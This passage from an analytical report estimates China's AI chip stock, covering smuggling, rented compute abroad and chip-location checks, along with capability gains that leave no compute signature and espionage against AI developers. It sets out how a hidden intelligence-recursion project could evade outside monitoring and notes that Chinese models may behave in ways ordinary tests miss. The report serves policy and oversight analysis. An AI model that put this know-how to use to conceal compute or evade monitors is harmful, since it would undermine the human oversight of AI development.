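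So most of the remaining 1.8 million H100-equivalents are in buildings that nobody has examined. They would fill 22 sites the size of Huawei's, or average about 7,000 in each of the 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by May 2025. Federal Reserve (2026) staff likewise treat the data on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound. Press reports keep identifying more sites. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) names the buyer, chip and region for about a tenth of Huawei's expected output this year.

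### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a US think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Allowing for the unreliability of such listings, it estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by what each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 660,000.

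Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total: a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and a case concerning Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Had investigators missed both, the public record would show only about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of smuggling comes to light. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced that rate, which nobody has measured for chips. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

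Trade statistics provide another check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some mismatch is normal. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. They add that the same customs code covers ordinary servers, but infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many of the servers contain AI chips.

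Nanos and colleagues, of the research company SemiAnalysis, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW have reached China. If that is IT power and all the chips are B200s, it would mean roughly 860,000 chips, or 2.2 million H100-equivalents. This calculation uses 1.74 kW per chip, which is the B200's own draw of about 1 kW plus Epoch AI's usual allowance for the equipment around it. The total is above the top of Epoch AI's range, although Epoch AI counted only to the end of 2025. The SemiAnalysis figure is hard to test because much of the evidence is available only to paying clients.

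The documents that outsiders can trace individually show far less. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips over six months, and it identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It considers these figures almost certainly too low.

### What China makes

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so the paper estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen to about 100 times by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

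Analysts can get these numbers wrong in two ways. First, they convert Huawei's chips into H100-equivalents using Huawei's own specifications, which ChinaTalk doubts the chips always meet. Second, they can miss a whole source of supply. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from TSMC. A 910C uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips, more than Huawei had sold by March 2026. The US government learned of the purchases only afterward, although TSMC is probably the most closely watched chipmaker in the world.

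### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk estimates that they can access about 1 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). Its analyst listed the clusters that Chinese firms are known to use, including a large one that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He estimated a plausible size for each from tenders and press reports, then added an allowance for undiscovered clusters. He also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

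*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, after excluding chips that belong to companies without a cloud business, chips sold to China and chips reserved for the leading American developers. China can't be renting more than that, but the range from 1 million to 9 million is wide.

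Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs because distance slows communication, but the delay matters little if the data is already on site. A state that counted chips only inside China would miss a project like the one in Malaysia. If it did find the project, sabotage would mean attacking a data center in a third country.

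American regulators have begun to close this gap. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that rent significant compute to firms with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or only about 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise the American lead in compute in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By that estimate, these channels would supply about half of Chinese firms' compute if they stayed open.

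### Checking where a chip is

The estimate for smuggled chips has the widest range in the table, and chips that could prove their location would narrow it. In most proposals, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip must be within 750 km and can't be in China.

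A slow reply proves much less, because networks are often slow, and a missing reply might only mean someone has switched the machine off. The check also doesn't show who is renting the chip, and it wouldn't help with the 904,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies made unless Beijing agreed to build it into them.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing software to help data center operators track their chips, including their location, but installation would be optional, and a smuggler would not install it. In practice, the checks have mostly been visits. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order, arranged by a broker for a Chinese appliance company, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. At Megaspeed, Nvidia cataloged servers with about 86,000 chips, while the company had imported at least 136,000. The visit revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips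 but not where they had gone. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

### How export controls change the count

Much of the evidence in this section comes from export controls, which make restricted chip sales illegal without permission and so produce licenses, indictments and inspections. In 2025 Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, according to Fortune (2025). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the November rule, says the aim is to stop firms from getting around the restrictions by renting.

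But the controls also give buyers a reason to hide their purchases. The top of the estimated range for legal imports is 1.4 times the bottom, while for smuggled chips it is 5.5 times, so a chip is much harder to count if it is smuggled. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that US rules could permit sales of about 900,000 H200s to China. Those sales would increase China's stock by nearly half, and almost all of the increase would appear in Nvidia's accounts. Allowing them would therefore give other governments a better view of Chinese compute, but China would also have more of it.

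Chinese buyers are also turning to domestic suppliers. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have overtaken Nvidia in their home market. Huawei is not publicly traded and discloses less about its sales than Nvidia does, so the United States may find it harder to count China's chips.

### What a remainder can prove

On these figures, the remainder limits a secret project inside China at the end of 2025 to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 3.2 million if every error ran in the project's favor. The practical limit is much lower, because Chinese companies use most of those chips to serve customers, who would notice if the chips disappeared. Colossus 2, which Cottier and Bye describe as the world's largest AI data center, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and China could hardly set aside that many without disrupting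 its own AI industry.

The count is of little use for detecting smaller projects. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 5% of China's stock, and the range of estimates for smuggled chips alone spans 13 times that number. Innocent delays could also leave a cluster's worth of chips unaccounted for. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips a year and each takes four months to go into service, about 500,000 are in warehouses or half-built data centers at any time.

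A total also can't show what the chips are for. A company preparing to sell cloud services, a company afraid of tighter export controls and a government preparing a bid for dominance would all buy as many chips as they could and might store some of them. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts make the mistake of inferring the chips' purpose from their number. The buyers' identity is better evidence of purpose, and so is a change in the pattern, such as large purchases by an unknown company with no customers. Learning about either depends more on spies and investigators than on accountants.

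China would have much better records to work from in counting American chips, but a much larger total to count. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, which would be about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A 1% error would be 144,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's whole campus in Horinger has. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their compute, so Beijing could not work out how much each was using even from a perfect list of chip owners.

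## Capability gains that leave no visible compute signature

A chip count gives an upper limit on what a rival could do this year, but that limit rises as developers find ways to get more out of the chips they have. A project's models can therefore improve while its buildings, power use and chip purchases stay the same.

### Cheaper training

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a developer needs, a year later, to train an equally capable model. The savings come from better architectures (the internal design of a model), better training methods and better data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. If a training run takes 100,000 chips today, a developer could match it next year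 with

100,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 17,000 chips

and with about 2,800 the year after.

It is very uncertain how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. One estimate ranges from no saving at all to a fiftyfold saving per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold as a best guess, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, possibly 60 (or 16 using the median), because it tracks how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. This rate applies to followers, who know the goal is reachable and can often copy published methods. Chip counts are therefore most misleading for a country that is catching up.

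They also mean that a fixed limit on chips would become less effective every year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain about 0.55 points a year, and they would still gain about 0.3 if training compute stopped growing. A freeze would slow progress by roughly half, though the 0.3 estimate is also very uncertain (0.1 to 0.5 points).

Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. This might give outsiders something to track, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and some of that money goes to outside suppliers. But a secret project could avoid those suppliers by generating data with its own models.

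### Improving a finished model

After the main training run, developers train a model further on particular skills in a stage called post-training. In reinforcement learning, one common method, the model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Anthropic informally estimates that post-training improvements are equivalent to a further threefold gain in efficiency each year.

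*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 model solved 39% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while R1, built on the same base model, solved 80%. The extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had needed.

Developers can also improve a model without more training, by writing software that lets it search, run code, check its work and divide a task among many copies. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed these techniques along with post-training and found that most of them improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An outside observer would see none of this work, because it consists of writing code.

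Another option is to use more compute on each question. An early version of R1 solved 78% of the same competition problems when DeepSeek took its first answer, and 87% when it took the most common of 16 answers. Few customers would pay for 16 times the compute to gain nine points, but the model's owner can use that much on any question it cares about. An intelligence service that tested only the public version, at the price customers pay, would underestimate what the owner could do with it.

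### Copying, spreading out and reallocating

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute. A developer can distill a rival's model too. The rival may notice unusual use of its service, but third countries would see nothing. Stealing the model itself would avoid even that 3%. On its own, either method can bring a follower about level with the model it copies, but not well past it.

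Training across distant sites reduces how many chips have to be in one place, though not the total number. Normally the chips in a training run exchange results every second or so, which requires very fast links. Google DeepMind published a method in 2023 in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on small models, this cut communication 500-fold with little loss of quality. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 14 machines across three continents. That run isn't evidence that a secret project could train a frontier model this way, since DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Google already trains its largest models across several data centers, though over its own fast network.

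Spreading out would defeat an observer who looks for large buildings, but not one who counts chips.

A company can move chips from customers to research without changing its buildings, its chips or its power bill. Customers might notice slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices, but a surge in demand has the same effects. A growing company may not need to take anything from its customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is growth of about 12% a month, so if its compute grows at a similar rate, the company could give one month's new capacity to research without reducing service to any customer.

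### The DeepSeek-R1 surprise

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025. OpenAI had announced o1, its first reasoning model, the previous September. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in competitive programming. It was somewhat behind on graduate-level science and well behind on factual questions, where it scored 30% to o1's 47%.

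Most of the argument about its cost came from a figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which had come out a month earlier. DeepSeek had trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same computing power but slower links between chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the cost was

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

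The report said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 itself until September 2025, in a peer-reviewed paper in Nature. Training had taken about 12 days on 512 H800s, which comes to $294,000 at the same rental price. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used older A100 chips for tests on a smaller model.

Many people took the $6 million to be the whole cost of matching OpenAI. According to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*, Nvidia lost a record $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many of its chips. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers, reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American developers. It inferred that the intelligence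 agencies had not done enough to give a warning.

People who followed Chinese AI closely were much less surprised. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, noted that they had been writing about the company for months. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions made for China, and put total server spending at about $1.6 billion. They compared citing the $6 million figure to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product.

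Their estimate covers everything the company had bought, while DeepSeek's figure covers a single training run, so the two are compatible. DeepSeek's figure also looks credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the standard formulas for training compute to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had not published R1's compute because the number would reveal more chips than the company wanted to admit, but the number was small when it came out. It excludes failed attempts, so the research as a whole may still have used a lot of compute.

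American officials also suspected that DeepSeek had obtained H100s illegally. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered the H800s before restrictions on them took effect. OpenAI researchers reportedly also suspected distillation, meaning that R1 had been trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web data that included AI-written text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall, could not rule out copying but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method could work without it.

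The hardware count was quite a good guide to DeepSeek's potential, although R1 is often cited as proof that such counts mislead. An analyst who knew in 2024 that DeepSeek could use 50,000 chips, 24 times as many as V3's training run needed, should have treated it as a serious competitor. The upper limit was correct, but few officials seem to have been looking at it.

The count could not have told the analyst that a model as good as o1 was about to appear. With the allowance for other equipment that Epoch AI uses, V3's training needed about

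2,048 × 0.7 kW × 1.74 ≈ 2.5 MW

and R1's about 0.6 MW, both well under the 100 MW below which Epoch AI misses many sites. Other developers can repeat the cheap step, too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a reinforcement-learning stage for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, that also used 512 H800s, for three weeks and $530,000. Washington learned about R1 because DeepSeek published it. Had the company kept the model to itself, a satellite would have shown the same buildings as the month before.

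Even so, R1 only matched a model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier, and OpenAI had by then shown results from a better one, o3. Missing a rival's progress toward a known level of ability is less dangerous than missing a project that pulls ahead.

### Results from unreleased models

In 2026 the surprises came from the leading AI developers. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of work by a single agent.

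If each agent kept one current Nvidia chip busy, the work took 10,000 chips and about 17 MW for less than four days. OpenAI's Abilene site alone has about 1 GW, so the work would have used less than 2% of its power. Satellite images and records of the site's electricity use would have shown nothing distinctive, because the agents' work was inference. An outside observer could have known that OpenAI had enough chips for the effort, but not that it was under way or that it would succeed.

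In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a long-open conjecture about quantum computers using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. A foreign analyst could have tested every model on sale without testing that one.

The cryptography findings matter more to a rival government because they bear on whether its secrets are safe. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers by an internal model on codes designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses that they did not publish. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to those findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses.

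Outsiders could see the reaction to the discovery. American officials urged a faster move to new codes, Britain's cybersecurity agency said the unpublished findings concerned cryptography now in use, and The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked for a pause in the research. Beijing could infer from this that something important had happened, but it could not tell which codes were weak or what the models could do next. A government project would have had no reason to issue a statement, and might have kept using the old codes in public to hide the discovery.

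Published test scores would not have helped either. On simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months, but it also indicated a speed-up in 38% of the simulations that contained none. The method works only on models that outsiders can test.

### Why chips still set a limit

New algorithms seem to need a lot of compute, both to find and to use. This is the best argument against concluding from all this that a government could build superintelligence in a few ordinary-looking buildings.

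Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model one by one and measured how much more compute it needed. Together with improvements from the literature, these accounted for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from innovations that help more as training runs grow, above all the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In their tests, its advantage over the previous design grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they trained to higher performance. A project with few chips would gain much less from the same idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by researchers at the University of Chicago, likewise found that the largest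 advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

This evidence is only suggestive, because Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of up to about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

An intelligence recursion would need chips to run the AI researchers and more chips for their experiments. Hendrycks's example was a fleet of AI researchers working at 100 times human speed. The number of chips needed for 10,000 such researchers depends on three assumptions.

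- A person speaks at about 3 tokens a second (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), so 100 times human speed is about 300. Speech is a crude stand-in for thought, but the speed itself is realistic. It is the fastest tier, Nvidia says, in a test that Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026 to measure how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt.
- One Nvidia B200 chip produces 300 tokens a second in total at that speed, enough for one researcher. This is the weakest assumption, because output depends heavily on the size of the model and how much each agent has to read. The table also shows the result if it is about three times too low or too high.
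- One B200 counts as about 2.6 H100-equivalents and needs 1.74 kW, including the equipment around it.

| | Efficient | Middle | Inefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Chips for 10,000 researchers | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 7,800 | 26,000 | 78,000 |
| IT power | 5 MW | 17 MW | 52 MW |

Even the inefficient case would fit inside Huawei's campus in Horinger, and the middle case would use about 1.3% of China's estimated stock of chips. Hendrycks's full fleet of 100,000 researchers would need ten times as much compute, or 260,000 H100-equivalents in the middle case, which is slightly more than China's three largest known sites have combined.

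The footprint also shrinks as chips and software improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares falling prices for open models with falling hardware prices, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes its estimate that better algorithms alone bring about a threefold gain each year. Nvidia advertises up to 30 times more agent output per megawatt from its Vera Rubin systems than from the previous generation, and up to 15 times more from that generation than from the H200. These are a vendor's best cases, but they suggest that a project limited to older chips would need much more power and be easier to see. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents hides this difference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew only 2.6-fold.

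Experiments are harder to shrink. Ten thousand researchers at 100 times human speed could do the thinking of a million people. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025, or more than 300 chips for each of them. If each of the million needed only a tenth of that for experiments, the total would be

1,000,000 × 30 = 30 million chips

which is more than the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. No project could supply that many, so the AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results or would have to choose their experiments far more carefully than people do. Coordination is another limit. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine it.

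A hidden project would therefore be slower than an open one with the same AI researchers. Suppose it has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 26,000 to run the researchers, which leaves 74,000 for experiments. An open rival with as many chips as Colossus 2 would have about 1,074,000 left. If labor and compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, the hidden project's pace relative to its rival's is

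√(74,000 ÷ 1,074,000) ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter. If compute counts for only a quarter of the result and labor for the rest, the hidden project moves at about half its rival's pace. In either case it would need a head start, a stolen model or a rival that had agreed to stop.

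## Spying on AI developers, and what the United States and China can each see

A government can learn from a chip count that its rival has enough compute for an intelligence recursion, but it needs people or records inside the project to learn whether one has begun. A satellite would not have detected OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes problem, but anyone reading the staff's messages could have known about it on the first day.

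### What only an insider can tell

A government considering sabotage wants to know how a rival's unreleased models score on internal tests, what its researchers plan to try next, and how much compute it uses for AIs that do research rather than serve customers. Developers keep this information in documents, dashboards and chat channels.

A human source, such as an employee or a contractor, can explain what a test result means, whether colleagues trust it, and what managers plan to do but haven't yet written down. But recruiting a source usually takes months or years, and most employees know only their own team's work. An intelligence service that started looking for a source at the beginning of a 22-week recursion would probably still be looking when the recursion ended.

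Intercepted messages and hacked files cover many people and arrive quickly. In late 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telephone companies and taken call records and the contents of some calls. An intelligence service with similar access to a developer's internal messages could read a test score on the day the researchers got it. It would also collect many rumors, jokes and abandoned ideas, and it could suddenly lose access if the developer changed its software.

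Papers, model releases and company statements cost almost nothing to collect, but they come late and the developer decides what goes into them, so they are a poor guide to work in progress. They are most useful for checking other sources. If stolen test scores match the ones a developer publishes three months later, analysts can put more trust in the next stolen scores.

Even very good access might not settle the question. METR had help from Anthropic's staff and still could not say precisely how much faster the company's models were improving.

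### The record of thefts and intrusions

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said that in 2022, when an early-stage Chinese company was courting him, he began stealing information about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. They indicted him in March 2024, almost two years after the thefts began.

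In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he was helping the Chinese government. The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received a year minus one day, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five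 Chinese entities connected with him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The case is weak evidence of Chinese state spying but fairly strong evidence of poor security. Ding was disorganized and still took thousands of pages, and a professional intelligence service would presumably do better. The case also has little to do with monitoring. Ding's files would help a company build a data center, but Beijing could not use them to judge how close Google was to automating its research.

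Some intrusions came closer to what a monitoring service would want. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The public learned of it only the following year. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began a limited release of the model.

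*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer, according to The Washington Times (2025). Gladstone interviewed researchers, executives, intelligence officers and hackers. It also heard about an AI data center from which attackers had stolen intellectual property, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Gladstone redacted parts of the published version, and outsiders cannot test its conclusion because it depends on unnamed interviewees.

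By contrast, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as of December 2025. Both findings could be right, because a service that only wants to monitor a developer doesn't need the weights. DeepSeek-V3 takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, while an internal test report might take up one megabyte. A developer that watched for very large transfers could detect theft of the model but miss theft of the report.

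The companies do not claim they can keep governments out. RAND grades the protection of model weights on a five-level scale, and Attack Surface AI puts the leading developers at about level 3, which protects against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 must withstand a major power's top-priority operations, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the published state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A superpower could easily afford that, since it is less than half the price of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster.

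Anthropic's standard covers state-sponsored programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows developers' safety policies, points out that the standard leaves out programs that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind describes its planned security measures as recommendations, and some other developers have made no public commitments about security.

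### The two countries compared

Most analysts think China sees more of American AI than the United States sees of Chinese AI. The table compares nine sources of information.

| Source | China's view of American developers | America's view of Chinese developers | Who probably sees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Site plans and generator capacity, often online | Few permits, though officials announce the main data center regions | China |
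| Company accounts | Detailed filings from companies that sell shares to the public | Some filings from developers listed in Hong Kong, little from Huawei | China |
| Press leaks | Frequent and often detailed | Rare, because the state controls the news media | China |
| Staff movement | Researchers change jobs, travel and talk | Researchers meet fewer foreigners, and some face travel limits | China |
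| Published papers | Many, but seldom about how the newest models work | Often detailed, sometimes down to the chip-hours used | United States |
| Openly released models | Few of the best | Most of the leading ones | United States |
| Procurement notices | Government contracts, mostly for using AI | Tenders from universities, local governments and the military | United States |
| State control over firms | Private companies, which spies must enter one by one | Firms that must help the state, including against spies | China |
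| Counterintelligence | Uneven, and mostly up to the companies | Strong, with few legal limits on surveillance | China |

Much of China's advantage comes from how American companies work. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, contrasts them with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated even though the government hid it in the desert. Today's developers employ people who travel and publish, and they share their systems with contractors and cloud providers. *AI Security Priorities* warns that foreign governments are recruiting insiders and placing people in remote jobs under false pretenses, and that ordinary commercial background checks are not enough to stop them.

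Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American counterintelligence had fallen behind. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that after 2001 counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese spies. The White House has told agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it has for quantum technology. Washington also could not simply copy Beijing's methods. Magnier's *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026) reports that some witnesses at another hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures, which could drive away researchers the developers need.

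American spies work under much worse conditions in China. Between 2010 and 2012 Chinese counterintelligence broke up the CIA's network of informants there and, according to a 2017 New York Times report, killed at least a dozen of them. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. In March 2025 the press reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. That October, according to the South China Morning Post, Beijing barred people and organizations in China from sharing data with TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and had embarrassed Beijing a year earlier by finding a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI chip.

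This evidence is biased toward Chinese thefts. American companies and prosecutors publicize them, and witnesses who want more money for counterintelligence describe them to Congress. China says little about American successes, and the American agencies say less. In 2014, documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers and collected its executives' communications. Outsiders cannot know whether the agency still has access like that, but they shouldn't assume it has none.

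### What Chinese openness reveals

Anyone can download most leading Chinese models and test them in private for as long as they like. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's models from November 2025 or February 2026, depending on the test, which puts it four to seven months behind. CNAS (2026) examined the systems of seven Chinese developers in similar detail. A Chinese agency can't test American models this thoroughly, because the best ones run on their developers' computers and some never go on sale.

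Chinese officials also publish a good deal about infrastructure. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) uses government documents to describe a national program of eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters, with targets for total compute and for how fully operators use their equipment. One of the ten clusters is Horinger, where Cottier and Bye later measured Huawei's campus by satellite.

Chinese developers also depend on American companies, which gives Washington another way to see their work. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. If so, the questions Chinese developers send to American models and the training data they buy should reveal which skills they are working on, and American investigators could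 ask the companies for the records. The committee's report has a public annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and also a classified annex, so American agencies evidently know more about Chinese developers than they publish.

The United States can learn only so much from China's open models. Carlos Perez, a director at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China runs models outsiders can't use, so the real gap between the two countries could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The committee also found that Chinese models can behave in ways ordinary tests may miss, and that Beijing's open-model strategy has entered its "monetization phase". Developers that want to charge for their best models have less reason to give them away.

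China probably sees more of what American developers are working on, while the United States sees more of what Chinese developers have finished. Work in progress matters more for a red line such as an intelligence recursion, so China has the advantage.

Beijing may be making less use of intelligence on American AI developers than it could. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence but want to put AI to use across the economy and society. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different direction partly to Beijing's policy and partly to the constraints on Chinese industry. Delaney likewise sees doubts about today's methods among influential people in China. A Chinese intelligence service might therefore obtain an American developer's test results that no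 senior official thinks matter. Better spying would then add little to deterrence until an American breakthrough changed minds in Beijing, which might happen too late.

### What an imbalance does

Suppose China can tell when an American developer moves from AI-assisted to nearly autonomous research, but the United States cannot tell when a Chinese developer does. The American developer would then have a strong reason to stop before that point, while the Chinese developer would have no such reason.

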